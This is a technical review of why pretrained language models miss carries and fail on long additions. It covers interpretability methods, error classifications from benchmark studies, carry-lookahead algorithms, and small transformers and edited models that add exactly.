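# Why pretrained language models make carrying errors and fail on long numbers

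## How a language model adds two numbers

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a given text continues. Any ability it has to add numbers comes from this training, not from a built-in adding procedure. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on adding pairs of numbers between 1 and 100 digits long. As the numbers got longer, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except the one that could run code. In most of the wrong answers, the model missed a carry, carried when it shouldn't have, or added digits from different columns.

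Addition is useful for studying these failures because the correct procedure is short and does not change with the length of the numbers. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) argues that a system that had learned the rule should continue to work beyond the lengths it saw in training, or at worst lose accuracy gradually as memory or precision runs out. The paper's models, trained on additions up to a fixed length, collapsed sharply beyond it. This result does not settle why large pretrained models fail on long numbers. They may have no sound procedure, or they may have a partly sound one that they carry out unreliably, which would also fail more often on long numbers because there are more steps to get wrong. Telling these possibilities apart requires knowing what the model computes on the way to its answer, and first,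 which steps addition involves.

### Column addition

Take 147 + 255, with the two numbers (the operands) one above the other. Columns count from the right: the units are column 0, the tens column 1, the hundreds column 2. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, work through this same sum, and their symbols are handy. The raw sum t_i is the sum of the operands' digits in column i, without any carry. The incoming carry c_i is what column i receives from the columns to its right, so c_0 = 0. Together they make the column total:

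T_i = t_i + c_i

The total then yields two things, a digit s_i for the answer and a carry for the next column to the left:

s_i = T_i mod 10

c_(i+1) = ⌊T_i / 10⌋

"Mod 10" keeps the last digit of the total, and the half-brackets round down to a whole number. The procedure for 147 + 255 is as follows.

| Column i | Digits | t_i | c_i | T_i | Result digit | Carry to the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
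| 0 | 7, 5 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 4, 5 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The result is 402. Column 1 has a raw sum of 9, so it produces a carry only because the 1 from the units column raises it to 10. A carry that passes through a column like this is a cascading carry. With two operands, the incoming carry is never more than 1, so a column with a raw sum of 8 or less never carries and one with a raw sum of 10 or more always does. Whether a column carries depends on the columns to its right only when its raw sum is exactly 9. Someone who overlooked the cascade here but got everything else right would write 302.

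Some papers number the columns differently. *The Shape of Addition* (2026), for example, counts positions from the leading digit, so its position 0 in a three-digit result is column 2 here.

### From prompt to answer

A model given the prompt "147 + 255 =" first splits the text into tokens, the units it reads and writes. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two of the models that Baeumel and colleagues tested, treat each digit as a token, so they read eight: 1, 4, 7, +, 2, 5, 5 and =. Llama-3-8B usually groups digits in threes, so it reads four: 147, +, 255 and =. This difference affects the errors the models make, but the same mechanism processes the tokens in all three.

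Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and the model keeps one such vector for every token position. This running vector is the residual stream. It passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, write the step as

h_t^(l) = h_t^(l−1) + a_t^(l) + m_t^(l)

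where h_t^(l) is the vector at position t after layer l, and a and m are the contributions of the layer's two parts.

The first part, attention, moves information between positions. It computes a_t from the vectors at position t and the positions before it, giving some more weight than others. The second part, a feed-forward network or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The numbers between the two multiplications are the MLP's neurons. Attention therefore has to bring information about the 7 of one operand and the 5 of the other to the same position before an MLP can combine them.

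What comes next in the text depends on the final vector at the last position, here the equals sign. The model converts that vector into one score for each token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

with z_k the logit of token k. Only differences between logits count. If the logit of "4" exceeds that of "3" by 2, the model gives "4" about 7.4 times the probability of "3". The model then picks a token from this distribution and appends it to the text, and the process starts again on the longer text until an end marker or a length limit stops it, as the review *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) explains for readers from mathematics education.

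A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers. A model with single-digit tokens needs three passes to write 402, one for each digit, and each pass can use the digits already written. Llama-3-8B can write 402 in a single pass. In both cases, the model has to determine the hundreds digit before writing the tens or units, the reverse of the order in the table, so it has to anticipate the carry. Each pass also has the same number of layers for a fifty-digit sum as for 7 + 5.

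### Direct answers and written working

All of this applies when the model answers directly, without writing intermediate steps, running code or using a calculator. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) call this "mental math" in *All for One*. Bie and colleagues asked for it with the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer."

A model that writes out its steps can start with the units, write "7 + 5 = 12, carry 1", and then move on to the tens. Each column gets its own forward passes, and the carry is in the text, where the model can attend to it. Column 1 of the example becomes 4 + 5 + 1. The model no longer has to anticipate carries from columns it hasn't added yet, at least if it works from right to left and records each carry.

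How much written working helps depends on how well the model writes it. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, compared answers with and without written working in three successive versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, on additions of two, four and six digits. Only the last version, which had gone through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, gained significantly from written working, by 6.2 percentage points. That figure covers only problems on which both kinds of answer finished within 2,048 tokens, and the last version often failed to stop on six-digit sums. The difference between its gain and that of the first version was also not statistically significant. A second experiment gives perhaps stronger evidence that the quality of the working matters, since all three versions answered more accurately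 when Dalton supplied them with working that the last version had written.

Working through a calculation in writing also takes a lot of text. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that models used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation, though the tasks that needed long reasoning were operations such as multiplication and division, not addition.

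Running code removes most of the difficulty because the computer does the adding. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution usually wrote a short Python script. The errors Bie and colleagues still found came from runs in which the model did not use the tool or copied the tool's output wrongly.

Errors by reasoning models are harder to trace to a cause. These models learn to write intermediate steps before they answer, often hidden from the user, so asking for just the answer restricts what they show more than what they do. If a digit is wrong, the cause may be one bad forward pass, a column misread partway through the hidden steps, or a mistake in copying the final answer. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied only answers produced in a single pass. Bie and colleagues' error counts for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are good evidence of what those systems get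 wrong, but weaker evidence about any particular mechanism within one pass.

### How researchers look inside

Researchers rely on measurements of the network and patterns in its mistakes to learn how the model reached an answer such as 402. Asking the model is of little use because it only generates more text in reply.

A probe is a small classifier or regressor trained to read some quantity from a model's internal activations. Baeumel and colleagues recorded the vector at the last position, at every layer, just before the model wrote the hundreds digit. They trained linear probes on 4,500 sums to predict each of the three result digits from that vector, and tested them on 500 other sums. If a probe succeeds on sums it has not seen, the vector contains the information in a form that a simple function can extract. A related technique, the logit lens, needs no training. It applies the model's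 own output step to a vector from an earlier layer, which gives the token the model would produce if it stopped computing there.

Neither method shows that the model uses the information a researcher can read. Dalton's probes could read carries in Olmo-3 with stable accuracy across layers. Dalton then tried to flip a carry from 0 to 1 or back, using problems in which the flip should change exactly one digit of the answer. Pushing the activations along the probes' directions did not control the carry correctly. A method that learns which part of an activation to swap produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of 64 test pairs for the first version of the model and 12.5% for the last. Replacing activations directly at one late layer never produced it. The model may still use the carry information. Dalton points out that the carry may be spread over many places or stored in a nonlinear form, or that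 the interventions may have targeted the wrong place. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes a clearer case from another arithmetic circuit, in which the MLP with the strongest answer signal under the logit lens was causally redundant in the full circuit.

The probe might also compute the sum itself. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) checked for this in a small Gemma model. At layer 5, probes already read the operands' digits with 88% to 100% accuracy, but probes for the result worked well only in much deeper layers. If the probes could add, they would have found the result at layer 5 too. This check is reasonable but not conclusive, because a few hundred training examples may be too few for a probe to learn addition from early-layer vectors, and the deeper layers may only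 make the remaining step easier. Sun and colleagues make the weaker claim that probes refine partial, noisy information about the result.

Interventions address the question of use directly. Stolfo and colleagues ran one prompt, say 25 + 7, and stored the output of a single component, such as one layer's MLP at the last position. They then ran a second prompt with different operands and put the stored output in place of the component's own. If the component matters, the probability of the first prompt's result r should go up and that of the second prompt's result r′ should go down. With P for the probabilities before the swap and Q for those after it, the measured effect is

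IE = ½ × [ (Q(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − Q(r′)) / Q(r′) ]

Suppose a swap raises r from 1% to 5% and lowers r′ from 80% to 40%. The two terms are 4 and 1, so the effect, their average, is 2.5. This shows that the component influences the answer, but not whether it passes on the operands or the result. To find out, Stolfo and colleagues added a control in which the two prompts had different operands but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. A component that passes on the operands should still have an effect here, while one that passes on the result should lose most of its effect.

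Ablation removes part of a model's computation. Nikankin and colleagues replaced the output of every component outside a proposed circuit with its average over all their arithmetic prompts, and found that the circuit alone accounted for 96% of the model's performance, measured by the logit of the correct answer. The choice of replacement strongly affects the result. Mamidanna and colleagues found that cruder ways of blocking early layers ruined performance, most likely because they gave later layers vectors unlike any they normally receive. Blocking attention to the marker that opens the text also ruined performance, although that marker holds no part of either number. Removing a component may also do no harm because another component duplicates it.

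Error statistics require no access to the network, so they are the only one of these tools that works on closed commercial models. They can rule out mechanisms that don't reproduce the observed errors, but they seldom identify a single mechanism. For example, the answer 302 for 147 + 255 is equally consistent with a model that never computed the carry into column 2 and one that computed the carry but failed to use it.

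Several groups using these tools have found much the same pattern, in which attention brings information about the operands to the last position and MLPs in the later layers produce the result there. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, Stolfo and colleagues located the attention step in layers 11 to 18 and the result in MLPs around layer 20. The effect of these MLPs dropped sharply when both prompts had the same result. In Llama-3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues found that only a few attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) matter, and that each copies from one operand or operator position. They also found that probes can read the answer at the last position from layer 16 on. Mamidanna and colleagues restricted the transfer in the same model to two middle layers and kept 99.5% of its correct answers on sums of three numbers, but only about 85% on sums of two.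 Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, saw the pattern in GPT-NeoX-20B but not in GPT-2 XL, which got at most 8% of its additions right. One capable model and one incapable model are too few to show that this pattern explains the difference in accuracy.

The circuit studies used operands small enough to fit into a single token, mostly below 300 in one study and never above 1,000 in any. Nikankin and colleagues and Mamidanna and colleagues also measured their circuits on prompts that the model answers correctly. These studies therefore explain fairly well how a model gets 147 + 255 right in one pass, but much less about what goes wrong when the numbers have forty digits.

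## What the mistakes in long additions look like

For numbers too long for the circuit studies, most of the evidence comes from the models' wrong answers. To collect these, Bie and colleagues at Google drew 100 random pairs of numbers at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked each model for just the answer, for a total of 10,000 additions per model. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without code execution. They also tried several other prompts, but none significantly improved accuracy.

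The grading was lenient. A program removed commas from the reply, found the run of digits closest to the correct sum, and accepted the reply if that run matched the sum exactly. If the correct sum is 1234, the reply "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" counts as correct, while "1 234" counts as wrong because of the space. Apart from odd cases like the last one, the errors in the study are wrong digits rather than formatting problems.

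At 20 digits, most of the models already made a noticeable number of mistakes. Accuracy fell further as the numbers grew, though models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones. Part of this variation is chance. With 100 problems per length and a true accuracy of 50%, the results for two neighbouring lengths will differ by 7 percentage points or more about a third of the time. But some of the variation is regular. GPT-5, for example, did better at lengths divisible by three. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (Yan, Lu and Xu, 2025) also reports that accuracy does not change steadily with length.

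### Three kinds of wrong answer

A column is a close carry if its total T_i is 9 or 10, because changing the total by one can change whether the column carries. The tens column of 147 + 255 is a close carry because its total, including the 1 carried from the ones column, is 4 + 5 + 1 = 10.

To find errors at such columns, Bie and colleagues compared each answer with the correct one from left to right, the order in which the model writes, and stopped at the first wrong digit. They counted a close carry error if that digit was one too small and the column to its right had a total of 10, or if it was one too large and that column had a total of 9. The answer 302 for 147 + 255 = 402 counts because the model left out a carry from a column with a total of 10. The answer 498 for 143 + 255 = 398 also counts because the model carried from a column with a total of 9.

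Some carrying mistakes are not close carry errors. In 199 + 199 = 398, the tens column totals 19, far above the threshold. A model that answered 298 would have missed the carry from that column, but under these rules the answer goes into the residual class, "other".

To detect misalignment, the program shifted one operand left by 1 to 10 places, added the numbers, and checked whether the model's answer began with the first six digits of this shifted sum. For example, 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but shifting the first number by one place gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006, so any answer that begins with 567900 counts as misaligned. A random answer would match all six digits only about 0.002% of the time. Bie and colleagues did not require a longer match because models tend to make more mistakes as they go on. They also excluded answers that repeated one of the operands, since a shifted sum often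 begins with digits copied from an operand.

A runaway answer is one with at least 50% more digits than the correct sum. The answer 679011011 to the last example would count as one. Some models often produced runaway answers, and a few of these answers were thousands of digits long.

An answer can meet more than one of these rules, so Bie and colleagues checked for runaway first, then misalignment, then close carry, and assigned the answer to the first rule that applied. The order makes little difference. Across all models, 8,081 answers met only the misalignment rule, 9,347 met only the close carry rule, and 543 met both.

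| Model | Share of mistakes that are misalignments or close carry errors |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% |

These shares exclude runaway answers. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were close carry errors, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's came from misaligning the operands. GPT-5 made far fewer mistakes than the other models in the table, so its percentage is based on less data.

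The two main classes of mistake also differ in how much of the answer they make wrong. On sums of 40 to 80 digits, most models' mistakes formed two clusters. Answers in one cluster needed only a few changes to become correct, and many were close carry errors. Answers in the other were wrong almost throughout, and many were misalignments, typically by one place in the Gemini and Gemma models and by three in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1.

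These labels describe the answer, not how the model arrived at it. A digit can be off by one for reasons unrelated to carrying. In a random sum, the column to its right totals 10 a little under 10% of the time, and 9 about as often, so roughly one in ten of these unrelated off-by-one errors would be labeled a close carry error by chance. Chance matches can't explain most close carry errors, though. For every wrong answer, Bie and colleagues recorded how far off the first wrong digit was and the total of the column to its right. The two combinations that define a close carry error were much more frequent than any other.

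The misalignment rule probably misses some cases. If a model writes ten correct digits and then misaligns the remaining digits, the start of its answer matches the true sum rather than a shifted one, so the answer will usually be labeled "other".

### Whether carry errors are independent

The close carry errors are interesting for the question of whether models have a sound procedure, because Bie and colleagues could test a very simple account of them. Suppose that a model gets every digit right except at close carries, and that at each close carry it makes a mistake with the same probability p, whatever happened at the others. If a sum has n close carries, the probability of a correct answer is

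P(correct) = (1 − p)^n

How many close carries a random sum contains follows from the digits. A column has 100 equally likely pairs of digits, of which 9 add up to 8, 10 add up to 9, and 9 add up to 10. Without an incoming carry, the total is 9 or 10 if the raw sum is 9 or 10, which is true of 10 + 9 = 19 pairs. With an incoming carry, the raw sum has to be 8 or 9, which is true of 9 + 10 = 19 pairs. Either way, 19% of columns are close carries. (The leading column deviates slightly because its digits can't be 0.)

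Two 50-digit numbers therefore have 9.5 close carries on average. If a sum has 10 of them and p is 5%, the model answers correctly with a probability of 0.95^10, or about 60%. With 100-digit numbers and 19 close carries, this drops to 0.95^19, or about 38%, even though the model is no worse at any single column. On this account, accuracy declines gradually, and the procedure doesn't break down at any particular length. Barman and colleagues would also expect a gradual decline from a system that has learned the rule.

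For the test itself, Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, which typically have about 75 digits. They kept only those that the model had answered correctly or had got wrong through a close carry error. For each model they then chose p so that the formula matched the observed error rate. The share of correct answers therefore fits by construction, and what the test examines is where the first error falls. If errors are independent, a model gets i close carries right and fails at the next one with probability

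P(i) = p(1 − p)^i

With p at 5%, the first error would come at the leftmost close carry in 5% of the sums, at the next one in 4.8%, and at the fifteenth in 2.4%. The observed distributions were often close to this pattern, and Gemma 3 27B matched it especially well. Several other models made fewer mistakes than predicted at the rightmost close carry. Bie and colleagues note that this fits a general rise in accuracy on the lowest digits. Another possible reason is that there is no other close carry to its right, so its incoming carry is never borderline.

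I̶ndependence is a fairly strong word for this result.

The test covers only the first error in each answer, so it can't show whether one carry error makes a second more likely. It also uses a single value of n, so it doesn't show whether p stays the same as numbers get longer. *The Shape of Addition* reports that the noise behind carry errors in small open models increases with the number of digits.

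Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, looked at accuracy across lengths and came to a different formula. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight kinds of task, including the addition of two numbers of equal length, and allowed the models to reason first. If every digit of the output had the same independent chance of being wrong, accuracy would follow the formula above with the number of digits in place of n. Raju and Netrapalli found that this fits their data poorly. They propose that small errors in attention build up over the length of the task and that the model goes wrong once the accumulated error crosses a threshold. Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and a number q of directions in which an answer can plausibly go wrong. For q = 2 it reduces to

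P(correct) = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²))

where c is the length. With r = 0.0001, accuracy is almost 100% at 20 digits, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. Independent errors that also gave 63% at 100 digits would give 91% at 20 and 40% at 200, so the threshold formula has a longer plateau and a steeper drop.

On addition, the formula fit Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that this model uses different methods at different lengths. When they told it to use one algorithm that works on lists of digits, its accuracy fit the formula too. This indirect evidence suggests that errors can come from an unstable choice of method as well as from unreliable execution.

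The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Bie and colleagues removed misaligned answers before testing for independence, while Raju and Netrapalli counted every wrong answer. Most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes were misalignments, so independent carry errors could explain only a minority of them.

Even where independence holds, it does not show why a model gets a close carry wrong, because close carries include two kinds of column. In 10 out of 19 close carries, the raw sum is 9, so the column carries only if it receives a carry, and a model that does not look far enough to the right can get it wrong. In the other 9, the raw sum is 8 with an incoming carry or 10 without one. The column's own digits then determine whether it carries, so a mistake suggests that the model has judged the total imprecisely.

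### Results from newer models

The newest models in Bie and colleagues' study date from August 2025, and results have improved a good deal since. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave each of ten language models 220 problems, 20 at each length. The problems were sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. These three models made errors only on the 40 sums of 300 or 1,000 digits, getting 3, 4 and 13 wrong, respectively.

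On 1,000-digit sums, GPT-6.1 Sol got at least 18 of 20 right. Each sum has about 190 close carries, so if the model's errors were independent close carry errors, p, the chance of an error at each close carry, would be about 0.06% or less. But 20 problems per length is a small sample. A model that failed on one sum in ten would still get all 20 right about 12% of the time.

These models also reasoned before answering. Each could write up to 32,768 tokens, enough to work through even a very long sum column by column. Five open-weight models solved between 149 and 199 problems and failed mostly because they ran out of tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol finished its three wrong answers well within the limit, and they looked just like its correct ones. Bie and colleagues' results have a related weakness. They call the models they tested reasoning models but do not report the reasoning settings, so some of those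 models may have worked through the sum before answering.

Tests that do rule out written working have mostly used tasks other than long addition. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, switched off reasoning and began each reply with "Answer:", so that the model had to continue with the result. With ten solved examples in the prompt, Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of four-digit multiplications right, but almost none of the problems with five to seven nested operations. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal test of multiplication, did not rule out written working, and some of the earlier models worked through the product step by step in their replies. Its June 2026 update reports that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 were right in all 35 attempts, with factors of up to nine digits. In May 2025 no model was marked right on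 the hardest of these products, but a rounding error had made the answer key wrong, so the comparison is unreliable.

None of these tests classifies addition errors by type, so it is unclear whether the 2026 models make the same kinds of mistakes less often or make different ones.

High accuracy on random sums can also hide a flaw in the procedure. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent edited the weights of small Qwen2.5 models so that they could add. Before the edit, accuracy fell as the operands grew from 1 to 30 digits. Afterwards, the models answered all 3,000 random sums in that range correctly. Yet the agent reported that a run of five to eight consecutive columns with a raw sum of 9 could still make the edited models fail. The chance that five given columns in a random sum all have a raw sum of 9 is only one in 100,000, so a test of this size will rarely include such a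 run.

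## What writing the leading digit first requires

The sums 4999 + 5001 and 4999 + 5000 differ only in their last digit, but the first equals 10000 and the second 9999, so the answers differ from the first digit on. In both sums, the tens, hundreds and thousands columns each add to 9 before any carry. The units column adds to 10 in 4999 + 5001, which sends a carry through all three, but only to 9 in 4999 + 5000, so nothing carries. A model that writes from left to right therefore has to take the last digit of the prompt into account before it writes anything.

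Ordinary column addition reaches the leading digit only after working through every other column, because each carry can depend on the one to its right. A model that computed one column per layer would run out of layers on long numbers.

### Carry lookahead

Chip designers face the same problem, since a circuit that computes carries one after another gets slower as the numbers get longer. Their solution, carry lookahead, starts by classifying each column by its own digits. *A logarithmic-depth quantum carry-lookahead adder* describes the classical version for binary numbers. In decimal, a column generates a carry (state G) if its raw sum is 10 or more, blocks any carry (B) if it is 8 or less, and passes on any carry it receives (P) if it is 9. The units column receives no carry, so a raw sum of 9 there counts as B.

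Two neighbouring columns combine into one wider column. If X is the state of the left one and Y that of the right one, the state of the pair is

X ∘ Y = Y if X = P, otherwise X

For example, P ∘ G = G, because the right column sends a carry and the left column passes it on. The rule is associative, because (X ∘ Y) ∘ Z and X ∘ (Y ∘ Z) both equal the leftmost state that isn't P, or P if all three are P. A circuit can therefore group adjacent columns in any way and combine many groups at the same time. *Fast Prefix Adders for Non-Uniform Input Arrival Times* (2014) compares several such groupings, from a serial chain to highly parallel ones.

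In 56728 + 43547, each column combines with its right neighbour in round 1. In round 2, it combines with the round-1 state two columns to its right, and in round 3, with the round-2 state four columns to its right. A column with nothing that far to its right keeps its state.

| Column i | Digits | t_i | Own state | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Carry to the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
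| 4 | 5, 4 | 9 | P | P | G | G | 1 |
| 3 | 6, 3 | 9 | P | G | G | G | 1 |
| 2 | 7, 5 | 12 | G | G | G | G | 1 |
| 1 | 2, 4 | 6 | B | B | B | B | 0 |
| 0 | 8, 7 | 15 | G | G | G | G | 1 |

Column 4 is still undecided after round 1 because its neighbour also sums to 9. In round 2 it combines with column 2 and becomes G. Each column then adds its incoming carry to its raw sum and keeps the last digit. From left to right, the totals are 10, 10, 12, 7 and 15, which give 0, 0, 2, 7 and 5. The carry out of column 4 becomes the leading 1, so the answer is 100275.

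Each round doubles the number of columns a state covers, so five columns take three rounds and a hundred take seven. The carry out of a column depends only on the first column whose raw sum isn't 9, starting from the column itself and moving right. An attention head reads from all earlier positions at once, so in principle it could pick out that first column in a single step instead of several rounds.

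### How often a long lookahead matters

In binary, half of all random columns pass a carry on. In decimal only one in ten does. If a model takes k columns to the right into account and there are more columns beyond them, the incoming carry stays undecided only if all k raw sums are 9:

P(undecided) = 10^(−k)

For random digits, one column of lookahead leaves 10% of carries undecided, two leave 1% and three leave 0.1%. Baeumel and colleagues give 1/19, or about 5%, for one column because they treat the 19 possible raw sums from 0 to 18 as equally likely. But ten of the 100 possible digit pairs add up to 9, the sum that leaves a carry undecided, while only one pair adds up to 18.

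A model that has to guess whether a column receives a carry will be right about half the time, because the probability of a carry is 45% with one column to the right and approaches 50% with more. A model that looks one column ahead should therefore get about 5% of digits wrong, and one that looks three columns ahead about 0.05%. On 50-digit sums, the first would get roughly one answer in ten completely right, and the second about 98%, even though it would still lack a complete procedure for carrying.

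The digits already written also provide information about the ones that follow. Suppose a model wrongly writes 3 as the first digit of 147 + 255. The 3 implies that the tens column did not carry, and since the digits in that column sum to 9, it can't have received a carry either. A model that stayed consistent with the 3 would write 9 next and end up with 392, while one that computed the tens digit afresh would end up with 302.

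With more operands, carries can be larger than 1. The largest possible carry with m operands is m − 1. A column's outgoing carry is undecided if the last digit of its raw sum is at least 11 − m, because the largest incoming carry would then push the total past the next multiple of ten. For random digits, all ten last digits are equally likely. With up to ten operands, the undecided share after one column is therefore

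P(undecided) = (m − 1) / 10

With random digits, the chance that a column's outgoing carry depends on its incoming carry is 10% for two operands, 30% for four and 90% for ten. With four operands, a column whose digits sum to 28 produces a carry of 2 or 3, depending on the carry from the column to its right.

Some undecided carries are still predictable. In a sum of four three-digit numbers, a tens column with a raw sum ending in 7 needs an incoming carry of 3 to reach the next ten, which the units column produces only 2.1% of the time. A raw sum ending in 9 needs a carry of at least 1, which occurs 93% of the time. Only raw sums ending in 8 are hard to predict, with the two outcomes split 40% to 60%. A model that always chose the likelier option would get the carry into the hundreds column wrong in about 4.9% of these sums, only slightly more than the 4.5% for two operands. If it chose at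 random between the two options, as Baeumel and colleagues assume, it would be wrong in 15%.

These probabilities also suggest why pretraining might leave a model with a short lookahead. Training penalizes the model by −ln p for each token, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. When a carry between two operands is undecided, the best a model can do is give about 50% to each of two digits, at a cost of ln 2, or about 0.69. Averaged over all the digits of random sums, the penalty for seeing only k columns is roughly

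L(k) = 10^(−k) × ln 2

Looking ahead one column lowers the loss by about 0.62 per digit, a second column lowers it by a further 0.062, and a third by 0.006. Sums are also only a small part of the text that a language model learns from. Numbers in real text aren't random, so the exact values will differ, but long carry cascades would have to be far more common there for the second and third columns to lower the loss much.

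### Writing the units first

Lookahead becomes unnecessary if the model writes the answer backwards. Lee and colleagues and Shen and colleagues took this approach in 2023, training models on answers with reversed digits. The model can then read each carry off the digit it has just written. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026), a study of models that can fill in the digits of an answer in any order, gives the rule, which in the symbols used here is

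c_i = 1 if t_(i−1) > s_(i−1), otherwise 0

When the previous column has a raw sum of 9, an answer digit of 0 means it carried and a 9 means it didn't.

Reversing the digits does little to help a pretrained model answer directly, because the model has learned from text with numbers in the usual order. More recent work uses the reversed order mostly for comparison. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) trained the same models with both orders. With the usual order, and with answers split into several tokens, probes could read later result digits in layer 3 with better-than-chance accuracy. The training penalty at that position doesn't cover those digits, so the models had learned some lookahead because the task required it. However, a model that looked only one column ahead could also produce better-than-chance results.

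Reversing the output also doesn't make a model learn the units digit first. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trained transformers to add four three-digit numbers, writing the answer forwards, backwards or in two scrambled orders. In every case, the models learned the leading digit first and the units digit last.

Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026), in *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, kept the usual order, with the leading digit first, and let the model correct earlier digits in writing. In their procedure for 147 + 255, the model writes 3 for the hundreds and 9 for the tens. The units add up to 12, so it adds 1 to the 9, turns the resulting 10 into 0, raises the 3 to 4 and ends with 402. They trained an 86-million-parameter model on 90,000 worked problems in the four basic operations, with numbers of up to three digits, and it answered over 80% of new problems correctly.

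Early in training, this model had a sound order of steps but carried them out unreliably. It already drew on the right earlier steps, as blocking its attention to a relevant step hurt its predictions more than blocking its attention to an irrelevant one. Yet it got many of the small calculations within the steps wrong, and so got most of its final answers wrong too. However, this evidence comes from written working, where the intermediate results are in the text.

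### Small transformers that add exactly

In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) asked whether a transformer can learn to handle long cascades without writing out intermediate steps. They trained 46 small models from scratch on only addition, subtraction or both. Nearly all had two or three layers, and each worked with numbers of one fixed length between 5 and 15 digits. Each digit was its own token, and the models wrote the leading digit first.

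A single-layer model for five-digit addition got 12,621 out of a million sums wrong. Models of this kind handle a carry from the neighbouring column but fail when the carry has to pass through that column from one further right. For 555 + 446 = 1001, such a model writes 0901. The hundreds digits add up to 9, and the model misses the carry into that column because the tens digits also add up to only 9 before the carry from the units.

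Random training data rarely contain the hardest cases. The deepest carry cascades occur in about three of every 10,000 ten-digit sums. Quirke and colleagues therefore changed some digits of one operand in 60% of the training sums so that more columns added up to 9. These harder examples sped up training but did not lower the final loss, which fell substantially only when the model had a second layer, with three attention heads per layer.

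A model counted as accurate if it made fewer than 10 mistakes in a million problems, and 29 of the 46 models met this standard. Among the two-layer addition models, all those for 5 to 13 digits met it, with at most three mistakes each. The 14-digit model made 199 mistakes, and the 15-digit model just missed the standard with 10.

The algorithm Quirke and colleagues derived from these models is carry lookahead. It gives each column the value 1 for generate, 0 for block or U (uncertain) for pass, and combines two values by the rule given above. They ran the algorithm itself on a million additions without an error. An automated search then found the parts the algorithm requires in all 27 accurate models that could add.

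To check that the models use these parts, the researchers kept 48 of a five-digit model's 152 components and replaced the output of the rest with averages. The model retained 94% of its accuracy, whereas keeping 48 randomly chosen components instead preserved none of it. A harsher replacement lowered the 94% to 62%. In four models, the researchers also swapped activations so that only the deciding carry changed, and only the answer digit that depends on it changed.

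This is strong evidence that the models resolve cascades, but how they do it is less certain. The algorithm, as described, resolves every carry by the equals sign, but probes found the resolved carries two or three tokens later, as the models were writing the answer. Quirke and colleagues also could not show that any single attention head selects the deciding column. They don't claim that large language models use the same algorithm.

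### An adder written into a pretrained model

A model trained only on arithmetic can devote all its capacity to it. In the November 2026 preprint *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah tested whether an exact circuit also fits into a general language model, using IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. He calculated, without training, the weights of a circuit that adds, subtracts and multiplies numbers with up to six digits. He then widened each model's residual stream and put the circuit into the new dimensions, leaving the original ones almost undisturbed. The circuit's nonzero weights make up less than 0.06% of each model's parameters.

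The main test had 1,200 problems that mixed the three operations. A separate set of 60 contained extreme carries and borrows, such as 999999 + 1.

| Measure | Granite 4.2 3B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|
| First number in the reply correct, original model | 15.67% | 47.33% |
| Circuit's own output correct | 99.17% | 100% |
| First number in the reply correct, with circuit | 97.08% | 99.50% |
| Extreme carries and borrows correct, with circuit | 93.33% | 100% |

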